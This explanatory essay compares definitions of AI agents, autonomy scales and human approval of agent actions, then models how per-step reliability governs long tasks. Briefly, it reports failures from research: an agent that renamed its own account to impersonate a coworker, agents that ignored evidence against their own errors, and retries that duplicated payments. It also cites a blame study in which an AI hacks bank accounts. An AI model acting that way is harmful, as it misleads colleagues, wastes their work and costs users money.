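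Chan and colleagues give the example of reviewing the literature on a topic. With a search engine, a person has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the summary. OpenAI's WebGPT could start from the topic and do some of the searching itself, so it had more agency than a search engine. They distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product they are making, so they are autonomous without having agency. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics to explain why agents carry new risks.

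*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven computer science definitions of an agent and derives four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. A system's principal is whoever it works for.

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Observes without affecting anything | No goal | No task in any domain |
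| 1 | Automates one task, with direct oversight of the rest | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, by a direct route | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Small effects through people, or larger ones in a simulation | One goal, by a longer sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs input for critical decisions | Small physical effects, larger ones through people, or full control of a simulation | Divides a goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different mental abilities |
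| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Larger physical effects, or very large ones through people | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Near-complete control of a physical environment | Also sets its own goals, without limit | All human mental work |

The efficacy column combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in. Effects can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and environments can be simulated, mediated by people or physical. Each set is numbered from 1 to 3 in that order, and the level is the sum of the two numbers minus one. A chat assistant that gives advice has constrained effects (1) through people (2), so it scores 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

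This scale has no level that fits most software agents. An agent that deletes a company's customer records isn't working in a simulation, relying on a person to carry out the deletion, or touching a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel faced this problem when they rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could use tools. They gave it a 3 because it acted mainly through people but could also affect the world more directly through computer operations.

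*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) combines minimum requirements for agents with a grading scale. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and track the state of its environment across interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements. Language models with tools are an edge case that depends on how the developer built the system.

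Bent grades the systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five properties: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A personal assistant that keeps a calendar, books travel and makes phone calls is intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at threshold. A robot vacuum cleaner is also intermediate on autonomy and temporal coherence. An intermediate grade for autonomy therefore shows very little about how much a system can do.

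In 2026, Lassiter and Bent collected existing tests for each of the five dimensions. One of these, the Tool Dexterity Index, measures tool use, which they place under environmental interaction. The index adds 1 each time a system makes the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for each misuse and 0.5 each time the system ignores a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. With seven good uses, two misuses and one ignored tool in ten opportunities, a system scores (7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. Such tests measure how well a system does something that agents do, but they don't establish how high a score it needs to count as an agent.

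### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any point.
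3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can watch a log of the agent's activity and use an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to rate risks inside companies. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely.

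Feng and colleagues claim that developers can set an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities. To illustrate this, they keep the model, tools and computer fixed and describe how one agent would respond at each of the five levels to a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. They also describe an agent that can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator, but has a great deal of autonomy, because it runs all day in the background without supervision.

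*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the same distinction into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and then decide what it may do, from A1 to A5. The paper compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. An advanced coding agent at C4, for instance, could be given up to A4 permission, where people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. The company might still limit it to A3, where a person supervises and the actions are generally reversible. The paper describes a data engineering agent that ExxonMobil has restricted in this way.

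The invoice job allows a simple test of the claim. The agent made four tool calls before its final message. Suppose the harness asks the bookkeeper to approve each call, and the bookkeeper clicks "yes" four times. The model could produce exactly the same text and find the same error in invoice 2291. Its autonomy would be lower than in a run without approvals, although nothing about its abilities had changed. (This would not put it at Feng and colleagues' "approver" level, where the agent asks only about exceptional steps. An agent that has to ask about every step is lower on their scale.)

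On longer jobs, the two are harder to keep apart. Checking 300 tool calls at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, so the approval rule limits how much work the agent gets done. People may also stop reading the calls they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate among Claude Code users at 93%. The software developer Simon Willison thinks Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces this constant approval, is a better solution because people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep the agent safe. If the user approves everything without looking, an agent that has to ask permission has nearly as much autonomy in practice as one that never asks.

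Data from real use give the claim some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's other services. According to a summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, but it should have jumped with each one if better models were the only cause.

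Changes in permission probably explain part of this. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Resilient Cyber reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the increase to growing trust. Some of the increase could also be due to selection, since people who dislike the tool's independence may never reach 750 sessions.

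Feng and colleagues' proposed way of measuring autonomy partly undermines their distinction between autonomy and capability. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually add user involvement until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5. But if a developer designed an agent to work entirely alone and gave it a weak model, it would score lower because it kept failing. The test therefore measures both how much autonomy the developer gave the agent and how much the agent is capable of using well.

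### Three systems scored

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 themselves. The other rows of this table apply their descriptions to a coding agent that asks before every action, such as Claude Code on its default settings, and to an always-on agent, such as a Dot.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in 2022 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
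| Coding agent that asks before acting | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Always-on agent | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The coding agent and the chat assistant both score level 2 for autonomy. That level describes a system that can do a range of tasks while a person stays engaged, and in both cases nothing happens in the outside world until a person acts. The coding agent scores higher for efficacy because it makes lasting changes to many files, and for goal complexity because it can divide a repair into ordered steps.

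If the user turns approvals off, the coding agent's autonomy rises to 3 or 4. Its efficacy may rise too, because it no longer acts in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define as a mediated environment, where its effects pass through a person's decision. One setting can therefore change two dimensions that are supposed to be separate.

The always-on agent gets a 3 for autonomy if it prepares an invoice and waits for approval to send it, and a 4 if its owner lets it send routine invoices without asking. It gets a 4 for goal complexity because it can find small tasks for itself but can't set goals without limit. Generality is a separate threshold that depends mainly on the model, so the two agents could get the same score for it.

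None of the four columns shows whether a system starts work without being asked. When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain why they give ChatGPT a 2 for autonomy, they mention that a person has to start its tasks. But AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets a 3 even though people have to start and end its games. An always-on agent could therefore have the same four scores as one that works only on request.

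### Where the definitions disagree

In the next table, the thermostat entry for Franklin and Graesser is their own judgment, and OpenAI and Bent explicitly exclude basic chatbots. The other entries follow from the wording of each definition.

| System | Franklin and Graesser | OpenAI (looser definition) | Anthropic | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT in 2022 | No | No | No | No |
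| Refund program with fixed steps | No | Yes | No | No |
| Invoice agent that can only read the ledger | Yes, while it runs | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
| Always-on agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four agree on the ChatGPT of 2022 and the always-on agent, but disagree on the systems in between. The invoice agent is the hardest to classify. It chose its own steps, but it did not change the ledger and does not need to remember anything afterwards. Bent requires a lasting effect on the environment and awareness that persists between interactions. If the bookkeeper changed one permission to let the agent correct the ledger, it would come much closer to meeting Bent's requirements, with the same model doing almost the same work.

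The definitions also use "autonomy" in different senses. Feng and colleagues use it to mean what a developer has designed the agent to do without its user. Bent includes the ability to recover from errors and unexpected situations, which is a capability. A skilled coding agent that has to ask before every action has low autonomy in the first sense but could have a good deal in the second. A company and a regulator could agree on whether a product is "highly autonomous" and still mean different things.

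### Does one property do most of the work?

Four properties recur in these accounts: access to tools, control of the loop, persistence, and starting work unasked. None is enough by itself to make a system an agent, since each has a counterexample.

**Tools.** A system can use tools without being an agent. OpenAI's weather assistant uses a tool, but it answers one question at a time and waits for the next. The refund program can move money, but it never chooses what to do next.

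**Persistence.** Keeping memory between sessions is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a system an agent. A chat assistant can remember a user's job and family for years and still only reply to messages, while a coding agent can repair a program in an hour and keep no record of it.

**Starting work unasked** is not enough to make a system an agent. Franklin and Graesser asked whether a definition from IBM would cover a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month. Such a program would start without a request and affect people's bank accounts, but every step would be fixed. ChatGPT's Pulse also starts unasked, and it does contain a language model, but it only produces daily updates to read.

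A chat assistant that chooses each web search after reading the previous results controls the loop on a small scale, but the user still only asks a question and receives an answer.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a system could have a model, memory, tools and planning and still not behave as an agent if nothing organises them around an aim. This is a fair objection to identifying agents by counting their features, but it doesn't mean that the features all matter equally.

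Control of the loop probably matters most. Without it, the other three properties describe software that has existed for decades: a program that calls other programs, a database and a scheduled job. When the model controls the loop, tools give it more actions to choose from, memory lets it continue the work later, and a schedule can start a job whose steps nobody has written down. Control of the loop is also close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification, and it is the centre of Anthropic's definition. But the web-search example shows that most people would not see a different sort of product unless the model also had tools that do more than look things up.

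There is some evidence that ordinary people draw the line in a similar place. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants in Britain and the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how much a user and an AI system were each to blame in a story where the system makes money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user told the system to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked only for money and the system chose the method. In a third, the system chose both the goal and the method.

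| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI when it chose the method, but their judgments hardly changed when it also chose the goal. Their ratings of who caused the harm followed the same pattern. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the system as a language model plus an agentic component, and participants judged the agentic component to be more of a cause.

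But the comparison changes the user's guilt along with the AI's freedom, because the user orders a crime in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second. The difference in guilt could explain much of the fall in blame for the user, and perhaps some of the rise for the AI. The experiments also measure how people assign blame, and a property could matter less for blame than for safety or usefulness.

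Starting work unasked matters for a narrower distinction, between agents that wait for a task and agents that look for one. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) treats the authority to start a task as separate from the authority to carry it out. Under Ferreira's strict test, an agent that runs on a schedule or in response to an event is still reactive, because something outside it has determined that it should act. Most current agents are reactive in this sense. A proactive agent would have to judge for itself whether anything needs doing. Ferreira imagines a personal agent that notices three things within a short time: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The agent could handle any of these competently and still fail its user by interrupting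 three times or by raising the wrong one first.

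## When is an improved technology a new kind of technology?

A definition can separate agents from chat assistants and still leave open whether agents are a new kind of technology. Laptops are easy to tell from desktop computers, for example, but most people would call both personal computers. Scholars who study technology faced this problem with engines, photocopiers and radios long before language models. They proposed several tests, which give different answers for agents.

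### A new working principle

The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) wanted to separate inventions from improvements. *The structure of invention* defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. Every technology exploits some effect, such as the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves. Its base principle is the idea of using that effect for a purpose, in this case to detect aircraft at a distance. Arthur considers a technology radically new if it achieves its purpose through a different base principle from those used before.

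One of Arthur's examples of a new technology is the jet engine. In the 1920s, aircraft designers wanted to fly faster in the thin air at high altitudes, where piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen and propellers produced less thrust. A jet engine throws a stream of gas backwards, which pushes the aircraft forwards without a propeller. James Watt's steam engine, by contrast, only improved on Thomas Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser but still worked on the same principle. Arthur notes that such an improvement can matter more to the economy than a true invention, so his test doesn't measure importance.

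Whether an agent is a new kind of technology depends on the purpose. Older software could find only the kinds of invoice error that a programmer had foreseen. The bookkeeper's agent works on a new principle by comparison, because a trained network chooses the steps. But a chat assistant already relies on the same effect, which is that a network trained on enough text can continue a document sensibly. The agent adds feedback from its own actions, a principle that thermostats have used since the nineteenth century.

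The age of the idea doesn't disqualify it, because Arthur thinks inventors always take their principles from something that already exists. Frank Whittle, one of the inventors of the jet engine, arrived at his design by replacing the piston engine in an earlier one with a turbine. It is harder to decide whether feedback gives the agent a new principle or is more like Watt's condenser, which improved an existing engine. Arthur accepts that such cases are often debatable. Feedback seems closer to the condenser, since a person who pastes each result into a chat window gives the model the same feedback more slowly.

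### The same parts, connected differently

In the mid-1970s, competitors began selling copiers that were smaller and more reliable than those of Xerox, which had invented the core technology. The new machines required little new science, but Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in the meantime. RCA had a similar experience with portable radios. Its engineers built a prototype in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it, and Sony entered the American market with portable radios that used technology licensed from RCA.

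Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain these cases by distinguishing a product's components from its architecture, the way the components work together. A company can know everything about the components and still fail when someone else connects them differently. The distinction gives four types of innovation, which the last column of the table applies to AI.

| Type | Core ideas behind the components | Connections | Henderson and Clark's example | Counterpart in AI |
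|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Same | Same | A better blade for a ceiling fan | A newer language model in the same chat window |
| Modular | New | Same | A digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one | A language model in place of a chatbot's scripted replies |
| Architectural | Same | New | A portable fan in place of a ceiling fan | An agent in place of a chat assistant |
| Radical | New | New | Central air conditioning in place of fans | An agent in place of a scripted chatbot |

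The invoice job fits the architectural type well, since the bookkeeper could have used the same model and files through a chat assistant. Developers have also changed the models by training them on tasks, but Henderson and Clark allow for this. A change in one component, such as its size, often triggers an architectural innovation, which remains architectural if the core idea behind each component stays the same. An agent's model is still based on the same core idea, a network that predicts text.

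If agents are an architectural innovation, experience with chat assistants should be partly useful and partly misleading. It still helps to know how language models make mistakes, but the habit of judging a system by its reply is misleading because an agent's closing message may not match the changes it made to files.

Henderson and Clark would also expect established companies to struggle, but OpenAI and Anthropic made successful chat assistants and then successful agents. This may be because chat assistants were still new. In Henderson and Clark's account, companies stop exploring other architectures once an industry settles on a dominant design, as carmakers did with the petrol engine. ChatGPT was less than three years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, so companies had had little time to become fixed on one architecture.

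### An existing technology in a new domain

Daniel Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, argues that the history of technologies resembles punctuated equilibrium, a theory from evolutionary biology. According to the theory, species change little for long periods, and new ones appear in comparatively short bursts. For technologies, the critical event is "speciation", when people apply an existing technology in a new domain. The technology may hardly change at that moment. It then develops quickly if the new domain has different standards of success and plenty of resources, and the resulting form may spread to other domains and displace older technologies.

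Levinthal uses the example of wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's early experiments to wireless telephony. In *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies*, Adner and Levinthal give the internet as a second example of a seeming revolution that did not come from an isolated technical breakthrough.

For language models, the new domain could be programming. Its standard of success is different, because a program has to pass tests, while a chat reply only has to satisfy a reader. Use changed quickly. For *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers, most of whom described moving from writing their own code to instructing agents. The technology then spread beyond programming, as Levinthal's account predicts. OpenAI based its workspace agents for offices on Codex, its programming agent. Agents haven't displaced chat, though, since ChatGPT still offered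 it when ChatGPT Work appeared.

By this test, agents put an existing technology to a new use, though programming was not an entirely new domain, since people were already pasting code into and out of ChatGPT in 2022. Agents introduced programming in which nobody read the intermediate steps, and it is unclear whether that is a new domain or a new way of working in an old one. The move from a physics laboratory to a telephone network is a much clearer case of a new domain.

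### New regularities at a larger scale

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) considers how a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind. He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that scientists could work out everything else from those laws.

He gives the example of a series of molecules that all obey the same laws. Ammonia is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, which can pass through the base and turn the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it turning over at a measurable rate, although in theory it eventually would. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do. A sugar molecule from a living organism therefore has a permanent left- or right-handed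 form, and chemists can ignore the process that dominates in ammonia.

Anderson says such changes become mathematically sharp in very large systems. One example is superconductivity, in which a material loses all electrical resistance. Physicists knew every law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did. In small systems, the changes are only approximate. An atomic nucleus has too few particles to have an exact shape, but physicists can explain its behaviour better if they treat it as shaped like a football or a plate.

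An agent's long turns show patterns that single replies don't. Users may stop reading approval requests when there are hundreds of them, even though each request is no different from the first. Compaction can also drop an instruction halfway through a job. This second problem occurs in very long chats too, so it comes from length and isn't specific to agents.

Both effects seem to grow gradually, so agents are more like the nucleus than the superconductor. Whether the models' skills ever improve suddenly is a separate question. Anderson doubted that physics offers a useful parallel for complex biological and cultural systems. He was more confident that explaining a whole by taking it apart is far easier than predicting it from its parts. "It's only a chatbot in a loop" can therefore describe an agent's parts correctly without being much help in predicting what the agent will do in a three-hour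 job.

### Does a blurred boundary matter?

The lack of a sharp boundary between chat assistants and agents doesn't show that there is no real difference between them. The sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle, shows how this kind of reasoning goes wrong. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap, so even a million grains are not a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) explains that the argument also works backwards. A million grains are a heap, and removing one grain never seems to change that, so a single grain is a heap.

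The same argument can be made about agents. Suppose we rank systems by how many tool calls they make before a person looks at the results. A system that makes none is a chat assistant, and one more call never seems to matter, so a system that makes 300 is a chat assistant too. If we start from 300 and count down, the ChatGPT of 2022 becomes an agent. These conclusions contradict each other, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

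Philosophers disagree about where the mistake is. Some think that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and that a statement using it is true only if it is true under all of them. The four definitions of an agent in the previous section can roughly stand in for those meanings. The ChatGPT of 2022 meets none of them and an always-on agent meets all four, so both are clear cases even though the invoice agent is borderline.

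The boundary of "agent" is also blurred because agents differ in their tools, memory, triggers and control of the loop, and people disagree about which of these matters. A sorites argument needs a single scale, such as the number of grains in a heap, so solving the paradox would not settle that disagreement.

The paradox also does not show that agents are a new kind of system, because a word with a blurred boundary need not name a separate kind. "Tall" has a blurred boundary, for example, but tall people are not a different kind of person.

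### Where the tests disagree

The next table applies the four tests to separate changes in ChatGPT's history. The answers are judgments, and some are close.

| Change | New principle (Arthur) | New architecture (Henderson and Clark) | New domain (Levinthal) | New regularities (Anderson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra replaces GPT-3.5 in a plain chat window | No | No | No | Possibly, if it has new sorts of skill |
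| The same model runs in an agent loop | Debatable | Yes | Yes, if unread steps make a new domain | Yes, in long jobs |
| The agent looks for work unasked, as Dots do | Probably not | Partly | Possibly, for chores nobody would have requested | Unclear |

The agent loop is the strongest candidate for a change of kind, and a better model is the weakest. The loop is a fairly simple piece of software, but it made these systems a different sort of product. Better models account for much of the progress in agents since 2022, so an ordinary improvement may have contributed most to what these systems can accomplish.

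### The case for a new class of system

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) argues that the distinction between chatbots and agents in social science research is "architectural, not merely rhetorical". Statistical software automated calculation from the 1970s, the web automated data collection in the 2000s, and machine learning automated text analysis in the 2010s. Each helped with one stage of a project, and the researcher connected the stages. An agent can work across the stages, from the literature review through the analysis to a draft. Zhang's example is a set of 26 skills for Claude Code that takes a project through 18 phases, with five points where the work stops unless it meets a minimum standard.

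This argument holds even if the agent is no cleverer than the assistant. When a person connects the stages, they handle every intermediate result and can notice a mistake or change the plan, so explaining how the project turned out requires describing their decisions. When software connects the stages, the system makes many of those decisions, and rules that assume a person is making them no longer fit.

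Zhang overstates the contrast between agents and chatbots by saying chatbots have no memory, tools or access to files, since many chat assistants now have some of each. Zhang also finds that agents struggle with original theory and with the unwritten knowledge of a field, which researchers need at every stage. A person is therefore still needed throughout the project, even if the agent connects the stages.

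Companies also have an interest in exaggerating how much agents differ from earlier software. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who has worked on AI assistants for decades, complained to TRT World that some call any action by a computer "agentic", even looking something up on the web.

### The case for ordinary technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also work on testing agents, are the best-known defenders of the opposite view. They set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and oppose treating AI as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

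In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the idea to programming agents in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the result and taking responsibility for it. Agents have greatly reduced the work of building, but that was never the main constraint. In earlier studies, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people are still the bottleneck in deciding and delivering.

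They do not expect better models to remove it. Once an agent can make a decision, every competitor can use one to make it too, and people move on to harder decisions. Society can also choose, through law and professional norms, to keep people accountable for what they deliver. An engineer would then be like a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

Programmers' work had also been changing for decades before agents arrived. DeLong points out in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000, along with 2.25 million software developers, whose work is broader.

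The GitHub figures are less decisive than they look. Eight times the code in 1.3 times the releases means about six times as much code per release. Some of that code is probably waste, but some releases may also contain more than they used to, which a count of releases would miss.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) treat automation as a choice, arguing that AI can develop in different directions, including ones that help people and models work together. If so, agents that work alone are one branch of the technology, and chat assistants are not simply a less developed form of them.

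In an interview, Persuasion's Yascha Mounk objected that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal. Much of this dispute is about the word "normal". The jet engine was a new kind of engine by Arthur's test, but it was also normal technology in that companies built it, people operated it and governments regulated it. Agents could also be both. Osmani (2026) combines the two views from a programmer's perspective in *The Factory Model*, describing a step change in coding that leaves the core of software engineering unchanged.

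The disagreement is about who will decide what to do and deliver the result. The Dot that prepared a forgotten invoice made a small part of the decision, but its owner still had to approve sending the invoice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep that final responsibility and move on to larger decisions. If they are wrong, we should see people start handing over approvals too, including for work where a mistake would be expensive.

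## How can small gains in reliability open up much longer tasks?

An agent's job can take hundreds of steps, and each step is a chance to fail. A slightly lower error rate per step can therefore let a model finish much longer jobs. This is one way an ordinary improvement to a model could look like a new kind of system.

### From one step to a whole job

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. The agent then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. To find the number of steps it completes half the time, we set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). For a stricter target, such as 99%, we replace 0.5 with 0.99.

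| Success on each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a system's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, but it makes the tasks the system can complete at a given success rate about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

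When errors are rare, the task length an agent completes half the time is about 0.69 / e, where e is the error rate, 1 − p. Halving the error rate doubles that length, whether the rate falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. The curve becomes very steep as errors approach zero, but it has no sudden jump, so the claim that agents became a new kind of system at a particular level of reliability needs some other basis.

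### Repairing errors

Many errors don't ruin a job. When the program crashed in the bookkeeper's invoice job, the model wrote a better one. If an agent makes e errors per step and repairs a share r of them in time, only e(1 − r) errors per step ruin the job, and the length of task it can complete half the time becomes about 0.69 / (e(1 − r)) steps.

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none of them has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs half its errors, it has the same chance of completing 139 steps, and if it repairs 90%, 693 steps. Repairing 90% of errors therefore lengthens the tasks an agent can complete as much as making 90% fewer errors would.

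In a chat, the person can catch many errors before they affect the next step. An agent working alone has to catch its own errors, so a model that is reliable enough for chat can still fail at the same job as an agent.

Errors can also remain in a job for a while before they ruin it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The formula above gives nearly the same answer. Recovery is five times as likely as failure, so r is 5/6 and the chance of a fatal error is 0.5% per step. The chance of surviving 100 steps is then 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

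Real agents can be very poor at noticing errors. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

They also used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that agents could repair more errors by making better use of evidence already in the record. We can't determine r from these runs, though, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent repaired its error and succeeded.

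Some repairs make things worse. Wang and colleagues cite a test called UndoBench, in which an action took effect but its confirmation was lost. Retrying the action duplicated its effect in 53% of trials. An agent that resends a payment because it never received a receipt may pay twice, and restoring its files to an earlier state won't reverse the extra payment.

### Are errors really independent?

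Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, its chance of an error-free run would not have dropped below half until turn 69.

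The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by editing the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The larger that share, the more likely a model was to make an error at turn 100. Very large models had the same weakness, although they were almost perfect when the earlier totals were correct. One explanation is that a model trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

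Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped some models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking. The repair share r therefore depends on a model's ability to check its own work, which can fail.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions and Gemini one in 540. At those rates, both were right more than 99.8% of the time on a single addition, but GPT-5 could do 18 times as many in a row. Adding numbers is much simpler than most of the work agents do, so the size of this gap may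 not carry over to real jobs.

For more realistic tasks, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) used METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would then complete two days' work a quarter of the time. It would reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. The data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted fairly well, with 50% success on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks.

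Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. In this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

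This makes a large difference to work that has to be reliable. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate would give it 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while a k of 0.6 would give it 99% success only on tasks of about 30 seconds. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and makes the 99% length about 20 times longer, so nobody can say with confidence what length of task agents can complete 99% of the time.

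The failure rate may not actually fall during a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. Going from 10-minute to 20-minute tasks cuts the average success rate by 22%, but going from 100 to 110 minutes cuts it by only 7%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall when hard and easy tasks are averaged together. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's type of curve can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

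Zhao found that repeated runs contain more information. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at one-hour tasks as once at two-hour tasks. If the rate rises, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is more likely. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. An older set of results showed signs of a rising rate for the five strongest models. In a newer set, those signs disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed doing. The method assumes that longer tasks are not harder per minute, which the data cannot confirm.

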